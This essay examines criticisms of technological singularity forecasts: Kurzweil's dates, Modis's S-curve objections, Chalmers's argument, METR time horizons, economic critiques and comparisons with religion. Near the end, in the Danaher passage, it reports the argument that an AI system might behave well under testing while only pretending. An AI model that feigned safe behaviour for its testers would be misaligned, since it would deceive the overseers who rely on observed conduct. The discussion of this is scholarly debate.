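# Criticisms of technological singularity forecasts, and public wagers on machine intelligence and consciousness

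## What singularity forecasters predict

The technological singularity is a predicted point after which technological change, driven by machine intelligence, becomes too fast or too deep to foresee. Most people who forecast it expect machines to match human intelligence and surpass it soon afterwards. Several, most famously the American inventor Ray Kurzweil, have predicted the years in which these events will happen. Critics have attacked the dates, the trend curves used to derive them and the forecasters' motives, and a few people on each side have bet money on the outcome. Others have bet on questions about consciousness, meaning subjective experience.

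### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

The statistician I. J. Good proposed the mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good reasoned that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow that left human intelligence far behind. People would never need to invent anything again, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Good welcomed the prospect, and he opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building the machine early. He thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build one in the twentieth century, but nobody did.

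Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, popularized the word "singularity". In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence "within thirty years" and that the human era would end shortly after. Because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that enthusiasts had been making such claims for the previous thirty years, Vinge gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He saw four routes to it: intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. The first three depend on computer hardware, and his confidence was based largely on its steady improvement.

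Vinge also described how the singularity might fail to happen. Some researchers at a 1992 workshop estimated that the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Others suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people assumed, which could mean computers were short by a factor of ten billion. If the second group was right, Vinge wrote, hardware progress might begin to level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate increasingly complex design work, and the singularity would never happen.

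In 1999 Kurzweil predicted human-level machine intelligence by 2029, and in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* he predicted the singularity for 2045. He kept both dates in the 2024 sequel, according to Mediafax's *„Profetul” singularității*, and still held to them in September 2026, according to ma.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* (2026). In an interview about the sequel on the American radio programme Science Friday, he said human-level machine intelligence would probably arrive before 2029, but he saw no reason to change the date.

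Kurzweil bases both dates on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, the claim that the rate of technological progress itself grows exponentially. In RIA Novosti's *Ученый-гений предсказал точную дату конца человечества* (2026), he argues that economists imagine progress running 1, 2, 3, 4, when it runs more like 1, 2, 4, 8. The difference is small at first, but by the thirtieth term the first sequence has reached 30 and the second about 537 million. His evidence is mainly a long record of falling computing costs.

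Kurzweil has been more consistent about the year 2029 than about what he expects to happen then. On Science Friday, he predicted a machine that passes the Turing test, a test of conversation. On the technology network TWiT, he predicted artificial general intelligence (AGI). The term usually means a machine that can do about the full range of mental tasks people can do, but Kurzweil defined it there as matching what experts in every field can do, all at once. A machine might fool judges in conversation years before it matched every expert, so anyone scoring the forecast has to choose a version first.

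Descriptions of the 2045 event also differ. Kurzweil describes a merger in which tiny robots enter the brain through its capillaries and connect it to computers, and human intelligence grows a millionfold. But Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with him, describes it in Metatrends' *Ray Kurzweil, The Man Who Predicted the Future (with 86% Accuracy)* as the point where AI surpasses all human intelligence combined and starts to improve itself. Either event could happen without the other.

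At least the first of Kurzweil's dates, 2029, is no longer eccentric. In December 2025, Demis Hassabis, who heads the AI company Google DeepMind, expected AGI in five to ten years. By late 2026 he had moved his estimate to 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. He still counts continuous learning and dependable memory among the unsolved problems. His agreement lends some support to Kurzweil's first date but has little bearing on the second.

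### Three senses of "singularity"

Vinge, Kurzweil and Good did not all predict the same thing. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), an AI theorist who favoured Good's version, sorted ideas about the singularity into three schools and described a modest core claim and a stronger claim for each.

The first sense, Kurzweil's, is accelerating change. Its core claim is that technological progress speeds up further progress, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. The strong form of the claim is that change follows curves smooth enough for a forecaster to predict when a given technology will arrive.

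The second sense of "singularity" is Good's intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which intelligence produces technology that raises intelligence. In the strong form, which Yudkowsky compared to a nuclear chain reaction, each improvement triggers on average more than one further improvement of similar size, so the process grows until it meets a physical limit. If each improvement triggered only half of another on average, a single improvement would lead to two in total (1 + ½ + ¼ and so on) and the process would die out.

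Vinge used "singularity" to mean a point beyond which prediction fails, "where our models must be discarded", because minds better than ours would be making the decisions. Yudkowsky illustrated the strong form of this claim with IBM's chess computer, Deep Blue, arguing that you would have to play at its level to know where it would move.

Yudkowsky observed that the three core claims support one another, while the strong claims tend to conflict. For example, a forecaster might describe the year 2099 by extending today's hardware trend past the arrival of smarter-than-human machines. This contradicts the event horizon claim, which holds that the future after that point cannot be predicted. It also contradicts the intelligence explosion claim, since progress should depart from the old trend once faster minds are driving it. Kurzweil's dates raise a similar difficulty. He puts the singularity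 sixteen years after human-level AI, a gap that fits a smooth curve better than an intelligence explosion.

People still switch between different meanings of "singularity". In July 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declared that the singularity had arrived, but he described one continuous exponential with no decisive tipping point. He was describing accelerating change, and evidence for that is not necessarily evidence for Good's intelligence explosion.

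The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, also distinguishes a "speed explosion". Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of designers' work, and the designers are themselves machines running on the new hardware. The first doubling takes two years, the second one year, and the third six months. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on adds up to four, infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. Chalmers notes that physical limits make this impossible, but he doubts that human brains are anywhere near those limits. Speed and intelligence could each explode without the other, and he reserves the word "singularity" for Good's process.

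### Chalmers's argument

Chalmers rebuilt Good's reasoning as a set of premises, so that an opponent would have to name the one to reject. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

1. AI will exist before long, absent defeaters.
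2. Given AI, AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
3. Given AI+, AI++ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
4. So AI++ will exist before too long, absent defeaters.

Chalmers defines a defeater as anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a loss of interest, or a deliberate ban. He keeps the definition this narrow because his conclusion would be nearly empty if a defeater were anything that prevented a singularity.

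Chalmers offers two arguments for the first premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, and people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce human behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. He concedes that AI research has a long history of optimistic predictions followed by disappointment, and that this should lower anyone's confidence.

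The second premise depends on how the first AI is made. Some methods of making intelligence cannot be extended to produce anything smarter. People already make human-level intelligence by having children, but getting better at that does not produce geniuses, and neither does simulating a brain more and more accurately. Programmers, however, can nearly always improve a program, and researchers can improve a learning algorithm or train it for longer, so an AI made in those ways should soon be followed by a better one.

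Chalmers supports the third premise by mathematical induction. AI₁ is the first machine that is more intelligent than its maker. If AI₁ can build an AI₂ that exceeds it by at least the same margin, AI₂ can build AI₃, and so on. With a margin of 10 percent per generation, the forty-ninth generation would pass a hundred times the starting level. The argument depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Critics who argue from diminishing returns deny this thesis.

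Some psychologists doubt that intelligence is a single measurable quantity, so Chalmers also gives a version of the argument that does not assume it is. This version requires only a capacity that amplifies itself, such as programming ability, and a second capacity that people care about and that rises with the first. If machines that program well can create machines that program even better, and programming skill rises with skill in scientific reasoning, both skills will explode. Whether two capacities do rise together in machines is an open question for each pair.

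The argument gives almost no support to any specific date. Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. In 2010 he put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat more than one half and said he would be surprised to see it within thirty years. He also thought hardware trends were a bad guide because the main obstacle was finding the right software. The argument and the 2045 forecast therefore need to be assessed separately.

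### Intelligence, consciousness and the Turing test

Chalmers measures intelligence entirely by behaviour to set aside an objection from the philosophers John Searle and Ned Block, who hold that a machine could duplicate everything a person does and still lack a mind. The objection hardly affects the forecast, since a system with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it felt anything.

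The best-known behavioural measure is the Turing test, which the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. Judges converse by text with a machine and with people, and the machine passes if the judges cannot tell which is which. A pass would be evidence about what the machine can do but would not settle whether it has any conscious experience.

Specialists who work with similar technology disagree about whether AI systems have experiences. In Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, expects a large share of researchers to regard AI systems as serious candidates for consciousness relatively soon. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, denies that they feel or experience anything. Better test scores would not obviously change either man's mind, which makes consciousness much harder to bet on than capability.

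### What a bet must fix

Two people who want to bet on these predictions have to agree on a proposition, a deadline, a judge, the stakes and the odds, which are the ratio between the stakes. They also need resolution criteria, the written conditions for deciding who wins. "Machines will be intelligent by 2030" is too vague, because the loser can always dispute the meaning of "intelligent". So bettors usually choose a proxy, something observable that stands in for what they disagree about, such as a score on a named test.

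The stakes determine how confident each side has to be. Suppose a forecaster puts up $1,000 that a machine will perform some task by the end of 2030, and a sceptic puts up $3,000 that none will. If the forecaster gives the event a probability *p*, her average gain is 3,000*p* − 1,000(1 − *p*), or 4,000*p* − 1,000, which is positive only when *p* exceeds 25 percent. She can therefore be right to take the bet even if she thinks success is unlikely. Each side's break-even probability is its own stake divided by the sum of both stakes, so the sceptic should be more than 75 percent sure that no machine will succeed. With equal stakes, each side needs to be more than 50 percent sure.

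### The charges

Critics make five main charges. Some accuse the forecasters of curve-fitting, by picking milestones that lie on an exponential and ignoring the S-curve, in which growth looks exponential at first and then levels off. Others call the singularity a faith held without adequate evidence, a charge Yudkowsky had already heard as "geek religion". Some suspect wishful thinking, in which forecasters choose dates they can hope to live to see. Critics also point to the poor record of earlier predictions. The economist John Quiggin (2026) alludes to that record in *The Singularity has been postponed* when he puts superhuman AI twenty years away, "like fusion power". The fifth charge is diminishing returns: each gain in intelligence may make the next one harder to achieve, so that Good's explosion slows down before it has gone very far.

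## The charge of curve-fitting: Theodore Modis against Ray Kurzweil

Theodore Modis, a physicist who runs a forecasting consultancy in Switzerland, has argued for two decades that Kurzweil fits the wrong curve to his data. Modis holds that nothing in nature grows exponentially for long. He thinks Kurzweil's trends are the early stretches of S-curves, and that their ceilings are much closer than Kurzweil thinks. Modis says he collected some of the disputed data himself.

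### How Kurzweil builds his case

Kurzweil's best-known evidence is the falling price of computing. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) calculated how many instructions per second $1,000 bought, in constant dollars, for 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. He plotted the results on a logarithmic scale, on which steady exponential growth appears as a straight line, but his points curved upwards. Speed per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he was writing. He concluded that the rate of exponential growth was itself growing exponentially.

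Kurzweil attributes this acceleration to feedback. Engineers use the tools from one stage of progress to build the next, and as a technology becomes more cost-effective, people put more resources into improving it. He thinks biological evolution works similarly, so he treats the histories of life and technology as one accelerating process.

To show this longer acceleration, Kurzweil's 2005 book plotted historical milestones from the early universe to the Internet. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each event happened and the vertical axis shows the time until the next one, both on logarithmic scales. The points lie close to a straight line, with the time between events shrinking towards the present. In the 2001 essay, he estimated that the overall rate of progress was doubling about every ten years, which would give the twenty-first century some 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate.

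### Exponential and logistic growth

The simplest S-curve is the logistic curve. It describes growth whose speed is proportional both to what has already grown and to the room that is left, as with rabbits in a fenced field. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, writes it as

X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−a(t − t₀)))

where X is the size at time t, M is the ceiling, t₀ is the midpoint (when X is half of M) and a sets the steepness. Long before the midpoint, the term e^(−a(t − t₀)) is so large that the 1 beside it hardly matters. The formula then reduces to M·e^(a(t − t₀)), which is an ordinary exponential. So early data from an S-curve look just like data from an exponential.

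The two curves separate at a rate that is easy to calculate. If s is the share of its ceiling that the logistic has reached, the exponential is higher than the logistic by a factor of 1/(1 − s). When the exponential is 10 percent higher, 1/(1 − s) = 1.1, so s = 1/11. The ceiling is then eleven times the present level, and about one order of magnitude (a factor of ten) of growth remains. Other gaps give other ceilings:

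| Exponential is higher by | Share of ceiling reached | Ceiling as a multiple of the present level |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 101 |
| 10% | 9% | 11 |
| 15% | 13% | 7.7 |
| 25% | 20% | 5 |
| 100% | 50% | 2 |

Modis thinks most people would agree that the curves have diverged once the gap between them reaches 15 percent, which puts the ceiling at about seven times the present level.

The arithmetic is right, but it can locate a ceiling only once growth has begun to fall short of an exponential. If the data still match an exponential to within 10 percent, the S-curve can be at most one eleventh of the way up, so the ceiling is at least eleven times the current level and could be a million times that level.

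Modis needs another premise to turn this minimum into a maximum. He argues that a growing thing cannot have a serious impact on society until it has reached about 10 percent of its final size, and compares anything below that point to a tree seedling that rabbits can still eat. If computing is already changing society, it must be past that point and can grow no more than tenfold. He supports the premise with three cases. US oil production had reached 7 percent of its ceiling when cars had replaced horses, world population had reached 8 percent when its growth took off, and the number of transistors on a chip stood at 12.5 percent of its ceiling in 2012.

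Three cases are few, and the third assumes its conclusion, because Modis got the 12.5 percent from Gordon Moore's prediction that only three more generations of chips were coming. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, is named after Moore, a co-founder of Intel. The population case shows how loosely early data constrain a ceiling. In *The Singularity Myth* (2006), Modis fitted a logistic curve to twentieth-century population and got a ceiling of 9 billion people. In 2012, he fitted one to population over the past two thousand years and got 1.75 trillion, nearly two hundred times as many.

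Modis has a stronger argument about the "knee", the point where Kurzweil says an exponential turns explosive. An exponential has no such point. If a quantity doubles every year and the plot is scaled so that the last value reaches the top, the value four years earlier is at one sixteenth of the plot's height, so the curve looks flat until it bends sharply in the last few years. Extending the plot by ten years and rescaling it flattens the old bend and produces a new one a few years before the new right-hand edge. Modis drew one exponential at four scales, and the apparent knee moved from time 70 to time 7. The blog post *singularity is near* (2005) pointed out that anyone who draws such a curve up to the present will think the knee has just happened.

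Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, accepted that an exponential looks the same everywhere, but said that growth becomes explosive when it reaches levels that matter to people. His example was Arpanet, an early computer network, which grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000 in three doublings while only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later, he said, three doublings from 10 million nodes changed the world. This is a reasonable point about the Internet, but it places the knee of the curve where people start to notice the growth, and a forecaster cannot tell from the curve's shape when that will happen.

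### The milestone plot

Modis says that all the data behind the graphs in the first chapter of Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* come from two of his own articles, for which he had gathered lists of turning points from various sources. One list was the astronomer Carl Sagan's "cosmic calendar", and another came from the biochemist Paul Boyer, who supplied no dates, so Modis added them. A third consisted of Modis's own guesses, and another came from an assignment that a biology professor had posted online for a class. Kurzweil then added a fifteenth list, which according to Modis was the average of thirteen of the others, and presented the result as fifteen independent sources.

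If Modis is right about this, the plot has less support than fifteen agreeing lists would suggest, and the two men are arguing largely from the same dates. Any bias in those dates would then affect Modis's S-curve as well as Kurzweil's exponential. Some of the dates are uncertain. Modis put the domestication of fire at 325,000 years ago in his original list and at 700,000 years ago in a later one.

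The more serious problem is selection. People list recent events in finer detail than old ones, and this alone can produce a straight line. Imagine a family that writes down the main events in the history of its house:

| Years ago | Event | Years until the next event |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | Family buys the house | 32 |
| 32 | Adds a second storey | 16 |
| 16 | Replaces the kitchen | 8 |
| 8 | Replaces the boiler | 4 |
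| 4 | Repaints the front door | 2 |
| 2 | Buys a toaster | 1 |
| 1 | Changes a light bulb | – |

Each gap is half the age of the event, so the points form a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. The line appears because the family has forgotten the toasters and light bulbs of sixty years ago, not because anything in the house has sped up. The same pattern appears if events occur at a constant rate and the chance of listing one is inversely proportional to its age. The list will then contain as many events from 32 to 64 years ago as from one to two years ago, and the events will be evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale.

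One way to tell real acceleration from this effect is to compare lists from different periods. Old and new lists should crowd towards the same date if the acceleration is real, but each towards the year it was written if the effect comes from memory. The memory explanation has at least anecdotal support. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes how the American historian Henry Adams formulated a "Law of Acceleration" in 1904, based on the doubling rate of coal extraction. He later predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

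Modis raised the memory objection against himself in 2012, after someone told him he should have listed Facebook beside the Internet. He wrote that fading memory would be enough to explain the whole exponential pattern. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) answers that the most important events are unlikely to be forgotten, and that his fitted curve depends mostly on the six milestones since the Renaissance. This answers the problem of forgetting better than the problem of how to group events, because someone writing in 2025 still has to decide to count the Internet and AI as two milestones but electricity, radio, the car and the aeroplane together as one.

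Kurzweil also warns against using the plot to forecast. The writer Kevin Kelly had cited an extension of the line beyond Kurzweil's last point, and Kurzweil called the extension "utterly invalid". He said the graph shows only that acceleration has happened. He wrote that a forecast needs a linear scale for time, a logarithmic scale for the growing quantity, and reasons to think new technologies will sustain the growth.

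Gaps that halve at every *milestone*, unlike gaps that halve every *decade*, add up to a finite time, so infinitely many milestones arrive by a fixed date, as in Chalmers's speed explosion. The historian Michael Bess, in *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, uses this pattern to ridicule Kurzweil. Kurzweil had said that all the change of the twentieth century equalled twenty years of change at the rate of 2000, and that the same amount would next take fourteen years and then seven. Bess keeps halving and finds that after fifteen steps, about 27 years on, a twentieth century's worth of change takes eight hours.

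But under Kurzweil's stated rule, a rate that doubles every decade, the gaps between steps keep shrinking without ever reaching zero. The first two steps take about 12.5 and 6.6 years, close to his fourteen and seven, and the next two take 4.5 and 3.4. Bess's calculation therefore refutes a stronger claim than the rule implies, although Kurzweil invited the confusion by adding that the acceleration is itself accelerating.

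### Has change slowed down?

To make a forecast from the milestones, Modis defined the importance of a milestone as the change it brings multiplied by the time until the next one. He assumed that all his milestones were equally important, so the change each one brings is inversely proportional to the gap that follows it. In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, Modis (2024) fitted an exponential and a logistic curve to these values. The exponential predicted new milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, with infinitely many soon after. The logistic predicted the next two in 2033 and 2078.

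Modis, who began this update for a talk in 2021, counted none of the five and concluded that the exponential had failed. On his definition it clearly had, since change did not become infinite in 2022. Kurzweil's decade rule also does badly by this count. If one milestone took the 45 years from 1950 to 1995, and the rate doubled every decade throughout, about eight more should have arrived by 2026. But the test cannot settle much, because the result depends so heavily on who is counting. Kurzweil could reply that he counts smaller events as paradigm shifts, and another judge might well have counted the smartphone or gene editing.

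The logistic forecast then missed too. In 2025 Modis decided that AI was a milestone comparable to the Internet and dated it to 2023, ten years earlier than he had forecast. He refitted the curve, using only events since the domestication of fire, and now expects the next milestone between 2050 and 2052. He presents the new fit as broadly confirming the old one, but in 2002 he placed the moment of fastest change at about the time of the Internet, and he now places it most of the way from the Internet to AI. If growth were still exponential, repeated S-curve fits could keep placing the peak near the present. A long gap before the next milestone would support Modis, while another milestone on the scale of AI in the early 2030s would count heavily against him.

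He also offered more concrete evidence in 2012, and most of it has fared poorly:

- **Transistors.** Modis expected chips to gain less than a factor of eight. Intel's Poulson server chip, which he used as his newest data point, had 3.1 billion transistors in 2012. Apple's M2 Max laptop chip had 67 billion in 2023, more than twenty times as many. The two chips do different jobs, but the count kept rising well past his limit, at a pace somewhat slower than a doubling every two years.
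- **The Internet.** He declared the rush over for the time being. He expected use outside the United States and the European Union to level off at 33 percent of the population within ten years. The International Telecommunication Union estimated in *Facts and Figures 2024* that 68 percent of all people were online, which means more than 60 percent outside those two regions.
- **The US economy.** A logistic curve fitted the history of US output about three times better than an exponential did, on a standard measure of error, and Modis expected growth to slow progressively from 2013. According to official US figures, it averaged about 2.5 percent a year from 2013 to 2024, against about 1.8 percent in the previous twelve years, which included the 2008 financial crisis.
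- **Windows.** He observed that new versions of Microsoft's operating system were replacing each other faster after Windows XP, and inferred that the technology would be exhausted by the late 2020s. Windows 10 then lasted six years before its successor appeared, longer than XP had.

Logistic forecasts do sometimes work. Modis fitted a logistic curve to US deaths from AIDS up to 1988, and the curve projected a ceiling of 2.3 percent of all deaths. Later data followed it closely, while others were predicting catastrophe. Growth does level off, but it is hard to predict where, and Modis has repeatedly put the ceiling too low.

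### A new curve for every old one

Kurzweil agrees that each particular technology follows an S-curve. In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, he describes the history of computing as a "cascade" of such curves. As one method approaches its limit, pressure to find another grows, and the next method starts a new curve. Electromechanical machines gave way to relays, then to vacuum tubes, discrete transistors and integrated circuits. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 but thought computing would keep accelerating.

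This is a good reply to the simplest form of Modis's objection. We can infer little about overall growth from the end of one technology if another takes over, as has happened several times in computing. Modis responds that the cascade follows a larger S-curve. Stable chemical elements, for instance, were discovered in four waves over three centuries, and the waves together traced an S-curve. He adds, in *there will be no singularity extended* (2011), that growth is slow between one curve and the next.

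When products replace each other faster, Kurzweil sees acceleration, while Modis sees a larger S-curve nearing its ceiling. In Modis's model, the small S-curves get shorter once the large one has passed its midpoint, and the gains from each generation shrink too. Kurzweil's model requires each new technology to keep multiplying performance by a large factor, so deciding between the two means looking at how much each generation adds.

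Kurzweil's reply is hard to test if he predicts only that *some* new technology will arrive. If growth slows, he can say that the next curve has not started yet. To make the reply testable, he has to name a quantity, a pace and a deadline, and he has sometimes done so. In a discussion on Edge, about four years after his 1999 book, he said that three-dimensional molecular computing would be the sixth paradigm and would arrive in ten or fifteen years. Chipmakers started stacking memory in layers during the 2010s, but the processors that run AI systems in 2026 are still silicon integrated circuits, so molecular computing did not replace them by his deadline.

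The pace of improvement gives a clearer test. In 2001 Kurzweil said that computing speed per dollar was doubling every year and that the doubling time was getting shorter. In *Trends in GPU Price-Performance* (2022), Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu found that it doubled about every two and a half years across 470 graphics processors (the type of chip on which most AI runs) released between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, speed per dollar grows sixteenfold in a decade, while yearly doubling would make it grow a thousandfold. The gap is very large, although lower-precision arithmetic has helped AI programs more than this figure shows.

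The doubling time, which had fallen from three years to two and then to one, went back up. This is strong evidence against double exponential growth. Modis had been suspicious of the double exponential from the start, because Kurzweil got it by dividing rising performance by falling price, and such a ratio need not keep following the same curve. The weaker claim, that computing keeps getting exponentially cheaper at some rate, has held so far. A decade in which speed per dollar barely rose, with no new technology in production, would be evidence against that claim too.

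One reason it might happen is that, according to critics who argue from diminishing returns to research, each new curve takes more effort to start than the last.

Kurzweil also chose which trends to plot. The LessWrong *review of kurzweil the singularity is near* says he cherry-picked technologies that fit his law and left out many that did not. A fair test would list technologies without looking at their growth rates, then count how many improved exponentially.

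### Computing power and what people get from it

Even if all of Kurzweil's computing trends continue, it does not follow that machines will match human intelligence by a given date or that life will change beyond recognition. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson makes the first point in *The Singularity Is Far*. He shares many of Kurzweil's hopes and grants that Kurzweil understands that every exponential eventually flattens. But he doubts that the distance to human-level AI can be judged from hardware trends, because researchers do not yet know how to answer much easier questions. He compares the situation to an unsolved problem in mathematics, where even great mathematicians could not say how far they were from a proof. He also points out that progress in transport and energy seems to have slowed.

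Aaronson nevertheless guessed that human-level AI might take "many more centuries or millennia". Yudkowsky replied in the comments that Aaronson was mistaking his ignorance of how to build AI for knowledge that it was far off. He wrote that flight and atomic energy had looked fifty years away or impossible even when they were five years away. He agreed that Moore's law was no guide to the date. Yudkowsky's argument is the stronger one. An unsolved software problem cannot show that AI is centuries away, any more than hardware trends can show that it is near, and Aaronson's guess looks far too long now that the head of Google DeepMind expects AGI by 2028 or 2029.

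Quiggin argued in 2005, in an essay he republished in October 2026 as *The Singularity has been postponed*, that growth in computing power is not the same as growth in the economic value people get from it. A writer whose laptop becomes a thousand times faster, for example, does not write a thousand times as many books. If each doubling of computing power adds the same fixed amount to what a computer is worth to its owner, exponential growth in power produces only straight-line growth in value.

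The economic record supports Quiggin so far. At a doubling time of two and a half years, computing per dollar improves by about 32 percent a year, while the US economy has grown at 2 or 3 percent. *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, from CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton University, also points out that exponential growth is very common. An economy that grows at 3 percent a year doubles every 23 years, and nobody expects a singularity from that alone. Quiggin's argument would be much weaker if AI systems could replace most human labour, because more computing power would then mean more workers. But the computing trend was itself supposed to show whether machines will be able to do that.

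### METR's time horizons

A newer trend comes closer to measuring what machines can do. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, records how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that it completes in half of its attempts. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, at 320 minutes.

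Forecasters extend this line. A working month of 167 hours is about 31 times 320 minutes, or just under five doublings. METR calculated a doubling time of 89 days for models released since 2024, which puts a one-month horizon in early 2027. The doubling time over the full series since 2019 was about 196 days, which would delay that horizon to mid-2028. Changing the starting year alone therefore moves the forecast by about a year and a half.

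Soon afterwards, METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026) reported a correction that lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 percent. A 20 percent cut is about a third of a doubling and delays the forecast by only one or two months. More seriously, METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and the one-month mark is ten times that limit. By May 2026, METR could say only that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours.

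Modis's arithmetic applies here. If measurements can be off by 20 percent, an S-curve that has fallen 20 percent below its exponential could be mistaken for an exponential. Such a curve has reached a fifth of its ceiling, so with the horizon at 16 hours, it would level off at 80 hours, less than half a working month. The data are equally consistent with a ceiling a thousand times higher, or with a new training method that starts another curve, as Kurzweil would expect.

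Quiggin's question applies here too. An employer might get little value from a system that completes half of the month-long projects it is given if checking its work takes weeks. METR's tasks also come with clear instructions and a way to score the result, which many real jobs lack. To find out whether the trend continues, METR will need tasks that take skilled people weeks, and skilled people willing to do them.

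## The charge of faith: Horgan, Nordmann and Bringsjord

Modis thinks Kurzweil drew the wrong curve. Other critics doubt that curves explain why people believe in the singularity. They call the belief a faith, but they mean different things by this, and one criticism could apply to a forecaster without the others. The science journalist John Horgan and the religion scholar Robert Geraci point out that the forecasts closely resemble religious promises. Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher of science, complains that forecasters extend trends instead of giving reasons, and that this distracts the public from present problems. Selmer Bringsjord, a computer scientist and philosopher, argues with two co-authors that the case for a singularity lacks the support that rational belief requires.

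### The resemblance to religion

In June 2008 the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum published a special report on the singularity, under the nickname "the Rapture for geeks". Many American evangelicals believe that in the Rapture, Christ will lift the faithful to heaven. According to First Things' *Singularity Watch* (2008), one contributor asked why a mere journalist should question Kurzweil's conclusion that some people alive today will live indefinitely. The contributor answered, "Because we all know it's wrong", and then complained about gaping extrapolations. The complaint is worth checking, but the contributor's certainty is no better supported than Kurzweil's.

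Horgan was harsher in Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick* (2010), which he wrote after The New York Times ran a long article on Kurzweil. He called the movement a cult and described a 2008 conference, where he had debated Kurzweil, as "a revival meeting for the faithful". He thought the newspaper had implied that the singularity deserves respect because accomplished people believe in it. He replied that he knows accomplished Catholics and Buddhists, and that their faith does not make resurrection or reincarnation more credible. This is a good answer to an appeal to authority, but by the same reasoning, the believers' fervour is not evidence against the forecast.

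Horgan also disputed Kurzweil's science. Kurzweil had written that the brain is at least 100 million times simpler than it looks, because its design is in the genome, which compresses to about 50 million bytes. Horgan answered that neuroscientists and geneticists had spent the previous decade or two finding more and more complexity. Ten years after the first draft of the human genome, medicine had gained little from it, and trials of Alzheimer's drugs kept failing. He was right to distrust Kurzweil's figure, because short instructions can produce something very hard to understand. The rules of chess, for example, fit on a page, but nobody has worked out whether White can force a win.

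Horgan's argument has held up well against Kurzweil's promises about the body. Since 2023, doctors have been able to treat sickle-cell disease by editing genes, but nobody has come close to adding centuries to human life. The argument has held up less well against the forecast of machine intelligence. The AI systems of 2026 learned from enormous amounts of text and other data, and their makers did not need to reverse-engineer a brain first.

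Geraci's *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* traces the belief that people will upload their minds into machines to the apocalyptic beliefs of Judaism and Christianity. Geraci compared the popular books of Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec with texts such as 4 Ezra, 2 Baruch and Revelation, as he and Robinson recount. The ancient writers divide the universe into good and evil, feel alienated from the world as it is, and expect a new one in which the saved will have new bodies. In the modern version, machine intelligence takes the place of the good, and people must escape their frail biological bodies.

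Geraci adds that different attitudes to robots and AI are common in Japan. If so, culture may explain much of the forecasts' popularity in the West. That would not make the forecasts false, but their popularity would be weaker evidence that they are true, because it would depend less on the facts.

The resemblance has limits. The theologian Noreen Herzfeld, whose work Geraci and Robinson also describe, argued that enthusiasts for a posthuman future are at odds with most of what Christianity promises. Some believers in the singularity still welcome the comparison with religion. Cannon (2011), in *Technological Singularity as Religious Ideology*, agrees that the singularity is not itself a religion but thinks it is compatible with religious views. Others would hate the comparison, including the avowedly atheist communities Beth Singler has studied, which deride religion and aim to perfect human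 rationality. She finds that they return to religious stories all the same.

Defenders can reply that forecasters cite data and name dates, so events can prove them wrong. Forecasters do cite data, but preachers name dates too, so a forecast differs from a prophecy partly in how its author responds after the date has passed. William Miller calculated from the Book of Daniel that Christ would return by 1844, and some of his followers reinterpreted the prophecy when that did not happen.

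John Danaher, a philosopher writing for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, says that people usually seem to intend these analogies as insults. He offers a more useful one. Sceptical theists hold that the suffering we see is no evidence against God, who may have reasons beyond our understanding. Danaher thinks that some people who fear superintelligence reason in the same way when they argue that good behaviour in an AI system is no evidence of safety, because the system might be pretending. The comparison exposes a problem with this argument, since it is hard to see what else a tester could observe that would be evidence of safety.

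### Proudfoot on software immortality

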